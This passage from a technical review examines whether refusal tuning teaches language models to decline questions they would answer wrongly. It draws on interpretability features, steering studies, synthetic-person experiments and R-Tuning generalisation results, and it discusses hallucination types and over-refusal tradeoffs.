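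The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. A feature is active when it contributes to the sum. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature was active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film title "20 Angry Men". They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

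Steering a model means adding a direction to its hidden states while it runs, which tests whether the features affect its behaviour. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Preventing the model from using that direction greatly reduced its refusals.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any fine-tuning for chat, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed a signal the model already had. If refusal tuning works the same way, it only has to connect that signal to refusal, and abstention learned on questions about basketball players should generalise to questions about films.

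Anthropic's 2025 account of a "can't answer" circuit is consistent with this. As Itai and colleagues summarise it, the model refuses by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. When those features suppress it by mistake, the model hallucinates. Anthropic's researchers produced both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on the circuit.

These findings are consistent with those of Cheang and colleagues, because the features indicate whether the model knows the entity, not whether it knows the answer. Obama is a known entity whether or not the model remembers where he was born. A circuit that lifts refusal for known entities would therefore let the model answer, wrongly, that he was born in Chicago, and training that strengthens the circuit would help only with unfamiliar names. The two sets of findings also overlap on part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues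 found that adding the "unknown" direction weakened attention to the entity in the parts of the model that retrieve facts, and Cheang and colleagues saw weak attention to the name in unassociated hallucinations.

### Does the model use the features that steer it?

Steering can push a hidden state far outside its normal range. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, added a vector about twice as large as the hidden state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested whether the features affect refusal at the values they have on real questions.

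They reproduced the original effect in Gemma 2 2B, where strong steering raised refusals on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But when they set the "unknown" feature to a high value within its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval: −1.2 to 4.2).

They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped a feature's value between them. Gemma refused questions about unknown entities 28 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. If the feature caused that gap, inserting its "unknown" value should make the model refuse a question about a known entity, and removing that value should stop it from refusing a question about an unknown one. They repeated the test with a dense direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in refusals between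 unknown and known entities was 45 points.

| Direction | Gap produced by installing | Gap removed by removing |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The effects of the two single features were too small to distinguish from zero. The dense directions had larger but inconsistent effects. In Llama, installing the direction was almost enough to cause refusal, but removing it made little difference, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information.

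Che and Li confirmed on held-out entities that the features track familiarity, with AUROCs of 0.87 for "known" and 0.75 for "unknown". But the steering results don't establish how refusal works, because no single feature they tested controls refusal on its own. This is not a serious problem for refusal tuning, which adjusts many weights at once and can use information spread over many directions. It does weaken the claim that chat fine-tuning simply connected one existing feature to refusal.

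### Knowledge refusal and safety refusal

Refusals made for different reasons might also have something in common. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unsupported, one asking for something harmful or private, and a control for each that the model should answer. They subtracted the average hidden state of the controls from that of the refused prompts, which gave one direction for knowledge refusal and one for safety refusal.

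In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three of them refusal-tuned, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy.

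Itai and colleagues found much less overlap. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity between the most effective directions for knowledge and safety was 0.19. That is an angle of 79 degrees, compared with roughly 37 to 46 degrees in the study by Son and colleagues. The similarity is still well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in that model's 2,560 dimensions.

The methods may explain much of the difference. Son and colleagues matched the topic and wording of their knowledge and safety prompts, and reported the layer with the greatest agreement. Itai and colleagues drew the two kinds of prompt from different collections and compared directions from different layers. The small overlap still had visible effects. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, Qwen3-4B answered a question about a fictional film character that it had previously left unanswered, and invented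 an actress in its reply.

Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts and answered both controls, so the shared direction they found may represent that a model is about to refuse, rather than a similarity between the errors. Consistent with this, the direction raises the probability of words such as "sorry". The data did not include questions that a model now answers wrongly, which are the questions refusal tuning has to make it refuse. The overlap matters more for side effects, because training that changes one kind of refusal may also change the other.

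### Answerable questions and correct answers

Familiarity with an entity is also different from whether a question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separated correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. It tested five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on up to 300 questions each from SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each model, Wagner trained classifiers on its hidden states and on its confidence in the answer it gave.

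| Signal | AUROC for correct against wrong | AUROC for answerable against unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The hidden-state score for answerability barely separated correct from wrong answers. On a standardised scale in Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.90 for correct answers, 0.86 for wrong ones and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. The classifier still grouped wrong answers with correct ones when Wagner trained it without any wrong answers, so training labels that put the two together do not fully explain the result.

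This supports testing refusal separately on unanswerable questions and on questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

The near-perfect scores also overstate what the models represent. A classifier given only the words of the SelfAware questions scored 0.87, because unanswerable questions tend to cover different topics from answerable ones. Wagner then used CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise. A words-only classifier scored 0.59 on it, and classifiers trained on hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.73. Hidden-state classifiers trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without further training, so the two kinds of unanswerable question share a modest signal.

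That signal can improve behaviour. When instructed to point out false premises, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions his classifier flagged, the rates were 42% and 14%. The hidden states contained information that the model did not use when given the instruction alone, and fine-tuning might teach it to.

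### Familiarity or truth

The strongest evidence against Cheang and colleagues' conclusion would be a signal that separates correct from wrong answers about familiar subjects. Several studies report signals for correctness, but most mix different kinds of error. Wagner's hidden-state scores for correctness reached 0.80 to 0.88 in models with 7 billion parameters or more. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature in Gemma 2B that was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information and separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

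A detector can reach such scores without any signal for truth. Its AUROC over a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector scores 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only 0.5, which is chance, on associated ones, the errors about familiar subjects. With LLaMA's mix of 84% unassociated and 16% associated, it would score 0.86 overall, about as good as Wagner's best results.

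The same problem affects detectors from earlier work. Cheang and colleagues based their last-token probe and their probability score on *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which they list among studies that treat internal signals as a sign of correctness. Both methods did well on unassociated hallucinations and much worse on associated ones, a difference that an overall score would hide.

A probe that transfers to new datasets could still be detecting familiarity rather than truth, since a familiarity probe would also transfer if most errors in the new dataset came from missing knowledge. It would do poorly on questions that invite common misconceptions, where the subject is familiar and the wrong answer is widespread. This may be one reason the probes that Cho and colleagues trained only on such questions transferred badly, though differences in format could also explain it.

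In an early study that looked at misconceptions, *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) gave three LLaMA-2 models questions from TruthfulQA, each followed by a correct or false answer. On average, the correct answer changed the final hidden state more than the false one did. The difference was slightly larger for questions written to mislead models, as one would expect if the models had some signal for truth on familiar subjects.

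But the two answers also differed in wording, and the researchers could widen or narrow the difference by telling the model that it was good or bad at answering. The researchers also supplied the answers, as Cho and colleagues did. Even a real signal would appear only after the model had processed an answer, which is too late for a model that must refuse before answering. A model tuned by padding expresses its confidence after answering, so it might be able to use the signal.

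## Controlled training experiments on separate kinds of error

Measurements of hidden states can't show what a model will learn from refusal tuning, because the model may not learn to use a signal that a probe can find, or it may learn to compute a new one. Cheang and colleagues therefore tuned models on each kind of hallucination separately and counted how often the models refused afterwards.

### Training on one kind of error at a time

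The researchers again used LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with the same sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For the first training set, they took 1,000 sentences that had produced unassociated hallucinations and replaced the model's answers with refusals in ten wordings. They added 1,000 sentences the model had completed correctly and left those answers unchanged. In the second training set, the 1,000 refusals replaced associated hallucinations instead.

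Each model went through its training set once. The fine-tuning method was QLoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. The researchers then gave the tuned models 200 test sentences from each category and counted a response as a refusal if it matched one of the ten wordings. The results for LLaMA were:

| Refusals in the training set | Unassociated hallucinations refused | Associated hallucinations refused | Correct answers refused |
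|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| 1,000 associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | given only in a chart |

The first model learned to refuse most unassociated hallucinations about people who were not in its training set, but it refused associated hallucinations about as often as correct answers. With 200 sentences per category, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points fewer refusals of associated hallucinations to 7 more. This looks like the invented example in the theory section, where the signal had the same average for associated hallucinations and correct answers.

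Training directly on associated hallucinations hardly helped. LLaMA refused 33% of them after training on a thousand examples of this kind of error, 5 points more than after training on a thousand examples of the other kind. A difference of that size could easily be sampling error. Cheang and colleagues report similar results for Mistral.

The second model's refusal rate on correct answers would show whether it learned anything specific. The best probe for associated hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.69. If the signal is normally distributed, a model that made full use of it and refused 33% of associated hallucinations would refuse about 13% of correct answers. A rate near 33% on correct answers would mean the model had only become more reluctant to answer in general. The paper's text cites the 33% refusal rate on associated hallucinations as evidence of poor generalisation without giving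 the rate for correct answers.

### Over-refusal that the hidden states don't explain

The first model also did worse than a probe trained on the same number of examples. LLaMA's last-token probe caught slightly more unassociated hallucinations (87%) and wrongly flagged about a quarter as many correct answers (7.5%). Under the same normal assumption, the tuned model's refusals imply that the two groups are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the probe's AUROC implies about 2.1.

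Some of the over-refusal probably comes from the training rather than from overlap in the hidden states. One pass through 2,000 examples may have been too little for the model to learn accurately when to refuse. Longer training might recover some of the correct answers lost to refusal, but it is less likely to help with associated hallucinations, which even the probe separated poorly from correct answers.

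The similar refusal rates for associated hallucinations and correct answers also don't rule out a small success, because the correct answers were not sorted by how strongly they relied on the subject. Suppose half of them relied on it only weakly, and the model refused 45% of those but 14% of the rest. The average would be the observed 29.5%, but the model would be refusing associated hallucinations twice as often as correct answers that relied on the subject to a similar degree.

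The 82% has a different problem, which is that the training and test sentences used the same four forms, such as "The name of the mother of [person] is". The test therefore measured generalisation to new people but not to new kinds of question. Cheang and colleagues also don't describe matching the categories by type of fact. If LLaMA knew many dates of birth but few mothers' names, a model could avoid most errors just by refusing every sentence that asked for a mother's name. On the test, it would seem to recognise what it didn't know, but the same rule would fail on other kinds of question.

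The study also did not include a training set with both kinds of hallucination. Refusal tuning usually labels every wrong answer for refusal, and 84% of those would be unassociated on this dataset, so the first training set, whose hallucinations were all unassociated, is closer to normal practice. Larger models and larger training sets remain untested. Neither model had produced many more associated hallucinations than the 1,200 needed for training and testing.

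### Which errors remain

These refusal rates imply a change in the mix of errors that users see. Suppose a set of questions contains *c* correct answers, *a* associated hallucinations and *u* unassociated ones, and the tuned model refuses them at rates *r<sub>c</sub>*, *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>u</sub>*. If the remaining answers stay the same, accuracy on answered questions is

$$A=\frac{c(1-r_c)}{c(1-r_c)+a(1-r_a)+u(1-r_u)}$$

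The first model's refusal rates would leave about 2,472 of LLaMA's 3,506 correct answers, 1,012 of its 1,406 associated hallucinations and 1,329 of its 7,381 unassociated ones. Accuracy on answered questions would rise from 28.5% to about 51%.

The table repeats the calculation for the people with the most and the fewest Wikipedia views, assuming the same refusal rates for everyone. The figures after tuning are calculated rather than measured.

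| | All people | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before tuning | 28.5% | 52% | 5% |
| Accuracy on answered questions after tuning | 51% | 69% | 17% |
| Questions refused | 61% | 47% | 79% |
| Associated share of errors before tuning | 16% | 29% | 1% |
| Associated share of errors after tuning | 43% | 62% | 4% |

The number of associated hallucinations falls by 28% and the number of unassociated ones by 82%, so associated ones make up a much larger share of the remaining errors. For the best-known people, that share rises from under a third to nearly two thirds. A user asking about celebrities would see fewer errors than before, but most of the remaining ones would be the kind that the model produces with the same internal signs as a correct answer.

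The tuning would still be worthwhile for many purposes. Across the full dataset, it removes about 6,450 wrong answers and 1,030 right ones, so it is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than 0.16 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For the most viewed people, the threshold is 0.48, because the model gives more correct answers about them, which leaves more for the tuning to remove.

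Better training on unassociated hallucinations could improve these figures only up to a point. A model that refused every unassociated hallucination and nothing else would reach 71% accuracy on the full dataset and 79% on the most viewed people, and all its remaining errors would be associated hallucinations. The model trained on associated hallucinations refuses so few unassociated ones that its accuracy would be at most 35%, even if it never refused a correct answer.

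The weakest assumption in the estimate is that refusal rates are equal. Unassociated hallucinations about famous people may be harder to recognise than those about obscure people, which would leave more errors among the most viewed people. Correct answers about famous people may also be easier to recognise, which would reduce over-refusal. The first effect would lower accuracy and the second would raise it, so true accuracy for the most viewed people could be higher or lower than 69%.

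### Invented people with predictable facts

Cheang and colleagues collected errors that the models already made, and the two kinds differ in several ways at once. For instance, associated hallucinations tend to concern more popular people, and the model is more confident in them. To test whether a spurious correlation by itself makes refusal harder to learn, Wang and colleagues built a world in which they could change only the correlation's strength.

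They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. A coefficient, ρ, sets how strongly a surname predicts these attributes. With probability ρ, a person gets the value that a fixed table assigns to the surname. Otherwise the value comes at random from all *K* possibilities:

$$P(v \mid s)=\rho\,\mathbf{1}[v=m(s)]+\frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

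where *m*(*s*) is the value that the table assigns to surname *s*, and the bracket equals 1 if *v* is that value and 0 if not. With 100 possible cities and ρ at 0.9, for example, 90.1% of the people with a given surname come from the same city. With ρ at zero, the surname is no help.

Wang and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded versions of each. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 people from that group, mixed with refusal examples about people who had not appeared in pre-training. One refusal example paired a question about which academic discipline Daniela Yasmin Marshall focused on with the response "I don't know".

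The test covered two groups of 5,000. The first had appeared in pre-training but not in the fine-tuning questions, so the models should answer. The second was entirely new, so they should refuse. Both groups had the same distribution of names, which kept the models from basing refusals on particular surnames. Because the researchers had written all the training text, they knew which facts each model had seen and didn't have to infer this from its answers.

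As ρ rose, the models gave fewer correct answers about known people and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. This happened at every size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger models were no more resistant. Wang and colleagues call the decline substantial and plot the rates as curves.

### Why both rates fall together

Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from over-refusal, not from a failure to learn the facts. An appendix reports wrong answers and refusals separately for a medium-sized model, which gave almost no wrong answers about known people. A higher ρ also makes the facts easier to learn. At 0.9, a model that read only the surname could answer about 90% of the questions correctly.

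The model therefore refused questions about known people more often and questions about unknown people less often. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused both more often. The increase in both kinds of mistake shows that the model became worse at telling the groups apart, as expected if the correlation makes their hidden states overlap.

The loss function may explain this. In the example with 100 cities, a model that knows only the surname pattern has an average loss of 4.6 on the birth city when ρ is zero, since it can do no better than a random guess. At ρ = 0.9, its average loss is 0.78. Storing facts about individuals then lowers the loss much less, so pre-training may encode known people more weakly in the weights. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their theorem, in which unseen facts that follow a pattern look much like memorised ones.

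As in the theorem, the fall in refusals is less harmful than it looks if unknown people also follow the surname pattern, because most guesses at a high ρ would then be right. In a separate check, the models' answers about unknown people matched the surname table more often as ρ rose. This reasoning does not apply to the lost answers about known people.

A correlation in the wording of the questions had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues changed the refusal examples so that questions about one attribute, such as profession, tended to use one sentence pattern. Questions about known people used all patterns equally. As this correlation grew stronger, accuracy on known people and refusals on unknown people both fell. The model had probably learned to treat the sentence pattern as a reason to refuse. Developers can avoid this correlation more easily than the surname correlation, because they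 write the refusal examples and can give them the same mix of wordings as the answered questions.

### Refusal that stays with one attribute

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues also tested how far refusal spreads from one type of question to another. They trained six versions of the model, the first with refusal examples for one attribute, the second for two, and so on up to all six. They measured refusals on each attribute separately.

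Refusal did not spread from one attribute to another. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" about the birth cities of unknown people did not say it when asked about their universities. This held even when ρ was zero, so that no surname pattern could interfere. Over-refusal didn't spread either, so attributes without refusal examples kept their accuracy.

The result counts against the idea that refusal tuning connects a general signal for unfamiliar subjects to the words "I don't know". A model that used such a signal would have refused to name an unknown person's university as readily as their birth city. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that act as this kind of signal, and Kang and colleagues proposed that a model defaults to one response for unfamiliar questions in general.

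But the training data also allowed a narrower rule. If only questions about birth cities had refusal examples, every question about universities had an answer. "Refuse if the person is unfamiliar" and "refuse if the person is unfamiliar and the question is about a birth city" would then fit the data equally well, and the model learned the second. A model pre-trained on ordinary text might learn the first instead. Ordinary text mentions many names only once or twice, and the model may have had to represent familiarity to predict it. The small models were pre-trained only on biographies, in which every person appeared equally often.

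Wang and colleagues also varied which people appeared in the refusal examples. One version used the same unknown people for every attribute, and the other used different people for each. They report a stronger effect with different people, but refusal did not generalise to the remaining attributes in either version.

A shortage of examples seems unlikely to explain the narrowness. Refusals always made up 12% of the fine-tuning data. If that is a share of the examples, there were about 20,000 refusals alongside the 150,000 answered questions, far more than the 1,000 that Cheang and colleagues used. The fixed share affects the comparison between versions, since each attribute gets about 3,400 refusals when all six share the total. The model refused more reliably on an attribute when all the refusals concerned that attribute.

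The main results come from the version with all six attributes and the same people throughout, in which the refusals are spread most thinly. Training on more refusals might therefore have slowed the fall in refusals at high ρ, but it might also have increased over-refusal, which was already the main drawback.

### From invented people to natural data

Because only ρ changed between runs, the experiment by Wang and colleagues is good evidence that a spurious correlation can by itself make refusal harder to learn. It doesn't show how much of the problem in ordinary models comes from such correlations. Natural correlations vary in strength, and a name may carry several at once. Real people also differ enormously in how often they appear in training text, whereas each invented person had either 50 biographies or none, so the experiment included no one who appeared only a few times.

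In a step towards natural data, Wang and colleagues continued pre-training SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already trained on ordinary text, using a mixture of web pages and the invented biographies. Hallucination detectors again did worse as ρ rose. They report refusal tuning only for the models trained from scratch, so the study doesn't show whether richer pre-training would have made refusal more robust.

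The two experiments also concern different errors. In the invented world, the model hallucinates answers suggested by the surnames of people it has learned nothing about. The associated hallucinations in the Wikidata study mostly concern people the model has learned something about, and probably only a minority are guesses from surnames.

An error like naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace requires a familiar person and a fact that is either missing or overridden by a stronger association. The invented world has almost no such cases, because the biographies gave all six attributes for every known person and the models rarely answered wrongly about them. Researchers could create such cases by leaving one attribute out of some biographies. The model would then know the person but not, say, the birth city, and ρ would still control how strongly the surname suggested an answer.

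## Tests of refusal tuning on unfamiliar datasets

A model that learned to refuse questions about birth cities in Wang and colleagues' invented world kept answering questions about universities. Zhang and colleagues were far more optimistic after their 2023 tests of R-Tuning. They call refusal a "meta-skill", meaning that it doesn't depend on the task a model learned it from and that training on several tasks strengthens it. They tested it on new topics, a new dataset and questions that have no answer. Other groups soon ran similar tests, and how well refusal transferred depended a good deal on what had changed between training and test.

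### What average precision measures

To score a model tuned by padding, Zhang and colleagues combine the probability of its answer and the probability of "sure" into one confidence value. They rank the answers from most to least confident and compute the average precision (AP),

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

where *P<sub>k</sub>* is the share of correct answers among the *k* most confident ones, and *R<sub>k</sub>* is the share of all the model's correct answers that are among those *k*. *R* rises only when the next answer in the ranking is correct, so the score is the average of *P* at the positions of the correct answers. Suppose a model gives five answers, and the order is right, right, wrong, right, wrong. *P* at the three correct answers is 1, 1 and 0.75, so the AP is 0.92. If the two wrong answers came first, it would be 0.48.

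If the ranking is random, the AP is roughly equal to the model's accuracy. A model can therefore improve its score by answering more questions correctly, without getting any better at recognising its errors. For instance, LLaMA-13B had an AP of 69% on the MMLU subjects it was tuned on and 77% on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar subjects were probably just easier, since before tuning the model had answered 48% of their questions correctly, compared with 41% of those in the subjects it was later tuned on.

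The score also doesn't measure how often a model refuses. A model that added "I am sure" to every answer could still get a perfect AP, as long as it was slightly less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### New topics within one dataset

ParaRel is a collection of short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, in 31 domains. Zhang and colleagues tuned models on 5,575 questions from the first 15 domains and tested them on 13,974 questions from the other 16. They divided the subjects of MMLU in the same way. The comparison is with plain tuning, in which the model learns the correct answer to every question and its confidence is the probability of its answer. The out-of-domain scores were:

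| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, plain tuning | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, plain tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 | 77.41 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons. Its worse result with OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU means little, because that model answered at chance level and had almost no knowledge to recognise. Its worse result with LLaMA-7B on ParaRel matters more. The plain-tuned model got only 43% of those questions right, so its AP of 78% shows that its ordinary answer probabilities already ranked answers on new topics well.

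The two largest gains, of 13 and 10 points, came from the largest model, LLaMA-13B, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. On ParaRel, though, much of the 13-point gain comes from plain tuning's weak result with LLaMA-13B, which was 14 points lower than with LLaMA-7B. R-Tuning's score rose by less than 3 points between the two models. In all six comparisons, R-Tuning beat another method, which sampled ten answers from a plain-tuned model and used their agreement as the model's confidence.

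The replacement version of R-Tuning, which actually declines questions, gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues report how many questions each tuned model answered, and how many of those the original model had got right. From these figures one can work out how often the tuned models refused ParaRel questions that the original models had answered correctly or wrongly:

| Model | Correct before, familiar topics | Correct before, new topics | Wrong before, familiar topics | Wrong before, new topics |
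|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 12% | 37% | 80% | 69% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16% | 49% | 80% | 84% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17% | 40% | 84% | 86% |

The two larger models refused questions they would have answered wrongly at least as often on new topics as on familiar ones. But over-refusal, meaning refusal of questions they would have answered correctly, more than doubled, so they were worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. Measuring only refused errors would have missed this decline. If the refusal signal is normally distributed, the gap between errors and correct answers in LLaMA-7B shrank from about 1.9 standard deviations to 1.0.

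On MMLU, by contrast, LLaMA-13B was no worse at telling its errors from its correct answers on new subjects than on those it had been tuned on, though it was not very good at either. It refused 68% of its errors and 43% of its correct answers on the tuned subjects, and 65% and 37% on the new ones. Perhaps exam questions resemble one another across subjects more than ParaRel questions do across domains.

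Refusal spread to new topics in the R-Tuning experiment on ParaRel but not in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, perhaps because their fine-tuning data paired every question about universities with an answer. The ParaRel models were fine-tuned on no questions from the new domains, so they had not been trained to answer those questions regardless of what they knew. A developer who adds refusals on one topic to a dataset where every question on other topics is answered may therefore get less transfer than R-Tuning did.

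### New collections of trivia questions

In early 2024, Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 3,610 from Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. Both datasets contain short factual questions, but Natural Questions was harder for the model. Under the strict labelling rule, a question counted as known only if all ten of the model's answers were correct. This was true of 45% of the TriviaQA test questions and 25% of those from Natural Questions.

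Cheng and colleagues' main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions answered correctly plus the share correctly refused. A model given ordinary fine-tuning scored 75% on TriviaQA and 70% on Natural Questions, compared with 67% and 61% for the untuned model when prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They take this as evidence that refusal generalises. But a model that refused every question would score 75% on Natural Questions, more than the 72% their best tuned model reached.

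Looking at correct answers and refusals separately avoids this problem. The refusal rates below are the published counts divided by the number of unknown questions, and the other columns give correct answers as a share of all questions.

| Method | Unknown questions refused, TriviaQA | Unknown questions refused, Natural Questions | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Correct answers, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
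| Prompt only | 54% | 55% | 37% | 20% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84% | 72% | 29% | 16% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 70% | 61% | 39% | 21% |

On Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning kept about half of its advantage over the prompt in refusing unknown questions, but the fine-tuned model gave fewer correct answers than the prompted one on both datasets. Preference optimisation kept only about a third of its advantage, but on both datasets it led to slightly more correct answers and more refusals of unknown questions than the prompt did. A model can't improve on both measures just by becoming more cautious, so this is fairly good evidence that some ability to recognise missing knowledge transferred, though the improvement on Natural Questions was small.

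Yang and colleagues ran a similar test in late 2023 with LLaMA2-Chat-13B. They tuned it on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 5,325 unambiguous ones from Natural Questions. They also built two sets of 1,000 questions to test refusal and over-refusal separately. The first set covers scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have learned about. The second contains questions that the model generated and could answer.

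They compared several ways of labelling the training data. In the simplest, the model learned to refuse a question if all ten of its sampled answers were wrong. Another used the same rule but added a statement of confidence, such as "I'm absolutely certain", before the answers to known questions. A third, their version without a threshold, labelled each sampled answer separately. The table gives the prudence score followed by the over-conservativeness score for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

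| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Unknown papers refused | Known questions over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34% / 13% | 20% / 5% | 29% | 2% |
| Simple threshold | 48% / 10% | 31% / 10% | 34% | 8% |
| Threshold with confidence in words | 59% / 11% | 51% / 14% | 80% | 4% |
| Each sampled answer labelled | 68% / 16% | 65% / 24% | 86% | 9% |

The last method refused nearly as many questions it would have got wrong on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA, but its over-refusal rose by half. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B had shown the same pattern on new ParaRel topics. When the model expressed its confidence in words, its prudence fell somewhat and its over-conservativeness rose only slightly.

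The two threshold methods labelled the same questions as unknown, but one also trained the model to state its confidence on known questions. The model refused 80% of the questions about unknown papers after this training, compared with 34% after the other method, so stating confidence on known questions apparently helped it decline unknown ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the confidence statements provide a finer training signal, which helps the model learn where its knowledge ends.

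Yang and colleagues argue that their models aren't relying on a shortcut from TriviaQA. One model refused 80% of questions about unknown papers and 4% of known questions, but the two sets differ in subject as well as familiarity. A model could do well on both by refusing questions about recent scientific papers, whether or not it could answer them. Natural Questions is a more demanding test because its known and unknown questions come from the same source. On that dataset, the same model refused 51% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong and 14% of those it would have got right.

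### New tasks and question formats

Switching from one trivia collection to another is a much smaller change than switching from trivia to reading a passage. To cover a wider range of tasks, Zhang and colleagues tuned models on a mixture of five datasets: ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA, and two in which a model judges whether evidence supports a claim. They then tested the models on 10,000 questions from HaluEval, which was not in the mixture. R-Tuning had the higher AP at every model size: 73.9 against 72.1 at 3 billion parameters, 77.2 against 76.2 at 7 billion, and 80.4 against 75.7 at 13 billion.

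HaluEval resembles HotpotQA, which the models had trained on. Both datasets provide background text with each question. A HaluEval question might ask which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and a HotpotQA question might ask which of two magazines started first. The models could often find the answer in the text without recalling it from their weights, so HaluEval measures confidence in reading at least as much as awareness of missing knowledge.

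The comparison also doesn't show that training on several tasks strengthens refusal, because both models were trained on all five datasets. Testing that would require comparing a model tuned on five datasets with one tuned on a single dataset. On the test questions from those five datasets, R-Tuning had the higher AP in 9 of 15 comparisons, but the lower AP in all three on MMLU.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. They compared eleven existing methods, including one close to R-Tuning's replacement version, on four tasks, among them exam questions, sentence completion and a task about propaganda. Tuning did work very well on sentence completion, where the tuned ChatGPT was right about whether to answer in 75% of cases, more often than with any other method.

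Feng and colleagues argue that the stronger existing methods generalise poorly across knowledge domains because they need labelled questions for training or for choosing a threshold. They designed two alternatives that need no labelled questions, in which other language models review an answer or challenge it with conflicting information. At least one of these beat all the existing methods in 9 of 12 combinations of task and model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the 2026 study of training data, cites their work as evidence that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalises poorly across domains.

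This may be consistent with the results on Natural Questions. Completing a sentence and identifying propaganda require different skills from recalling a fact, and a model can get either task wrong without missing any particular fact. If refusal tuning mainly teaches a model to recognise unfamiliar subjects, it should transfer between trivia collections but help little with these tasks.

### Questions that have no answer

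In the R-Tuning study, Zhang and colleagues tested their models on questions that nobody can answer: 2,365 with false premises, 2,078 about invented concepts and 1,032 from the SelfAware dataset. Models trained with R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Plain-tuned models refused between 1% and 35%, even though their prompt gave them the option to decline.

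A replacement-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B refused at least 98% of the unanswerable questions in each dataset. The training recipe doesn't target unanswerable questions, so refusal had clearly spread to a new kind of question. But these tests can't show whether the models distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones. When Zhang and colleagues tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU by the same method, it also refused 98% of the exam questions on new subjects, all of which have answers.

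To measure how well a model tells answerable questions from unanswerable ones, researchers need the two kinds to match in topic and wording. A test might pair "Why can mice catch cats?" with "Why can cats catch mice?" Zhang and colleagues left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions. Even those would have been an imperfect match, because Wagner's classifier could separate them from the unanswerable ones fairly well using the words alone.

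The same limitation applies to ALCUNA, the other dataset Cheng and colleagues used, which has questions about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones. The prompt alone produced refusals on 92% of these questions, and ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 98%. The test left little room for improvement, and it contained no known questions, so it could not measure over-refusal.

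### Which training examples produce abstention

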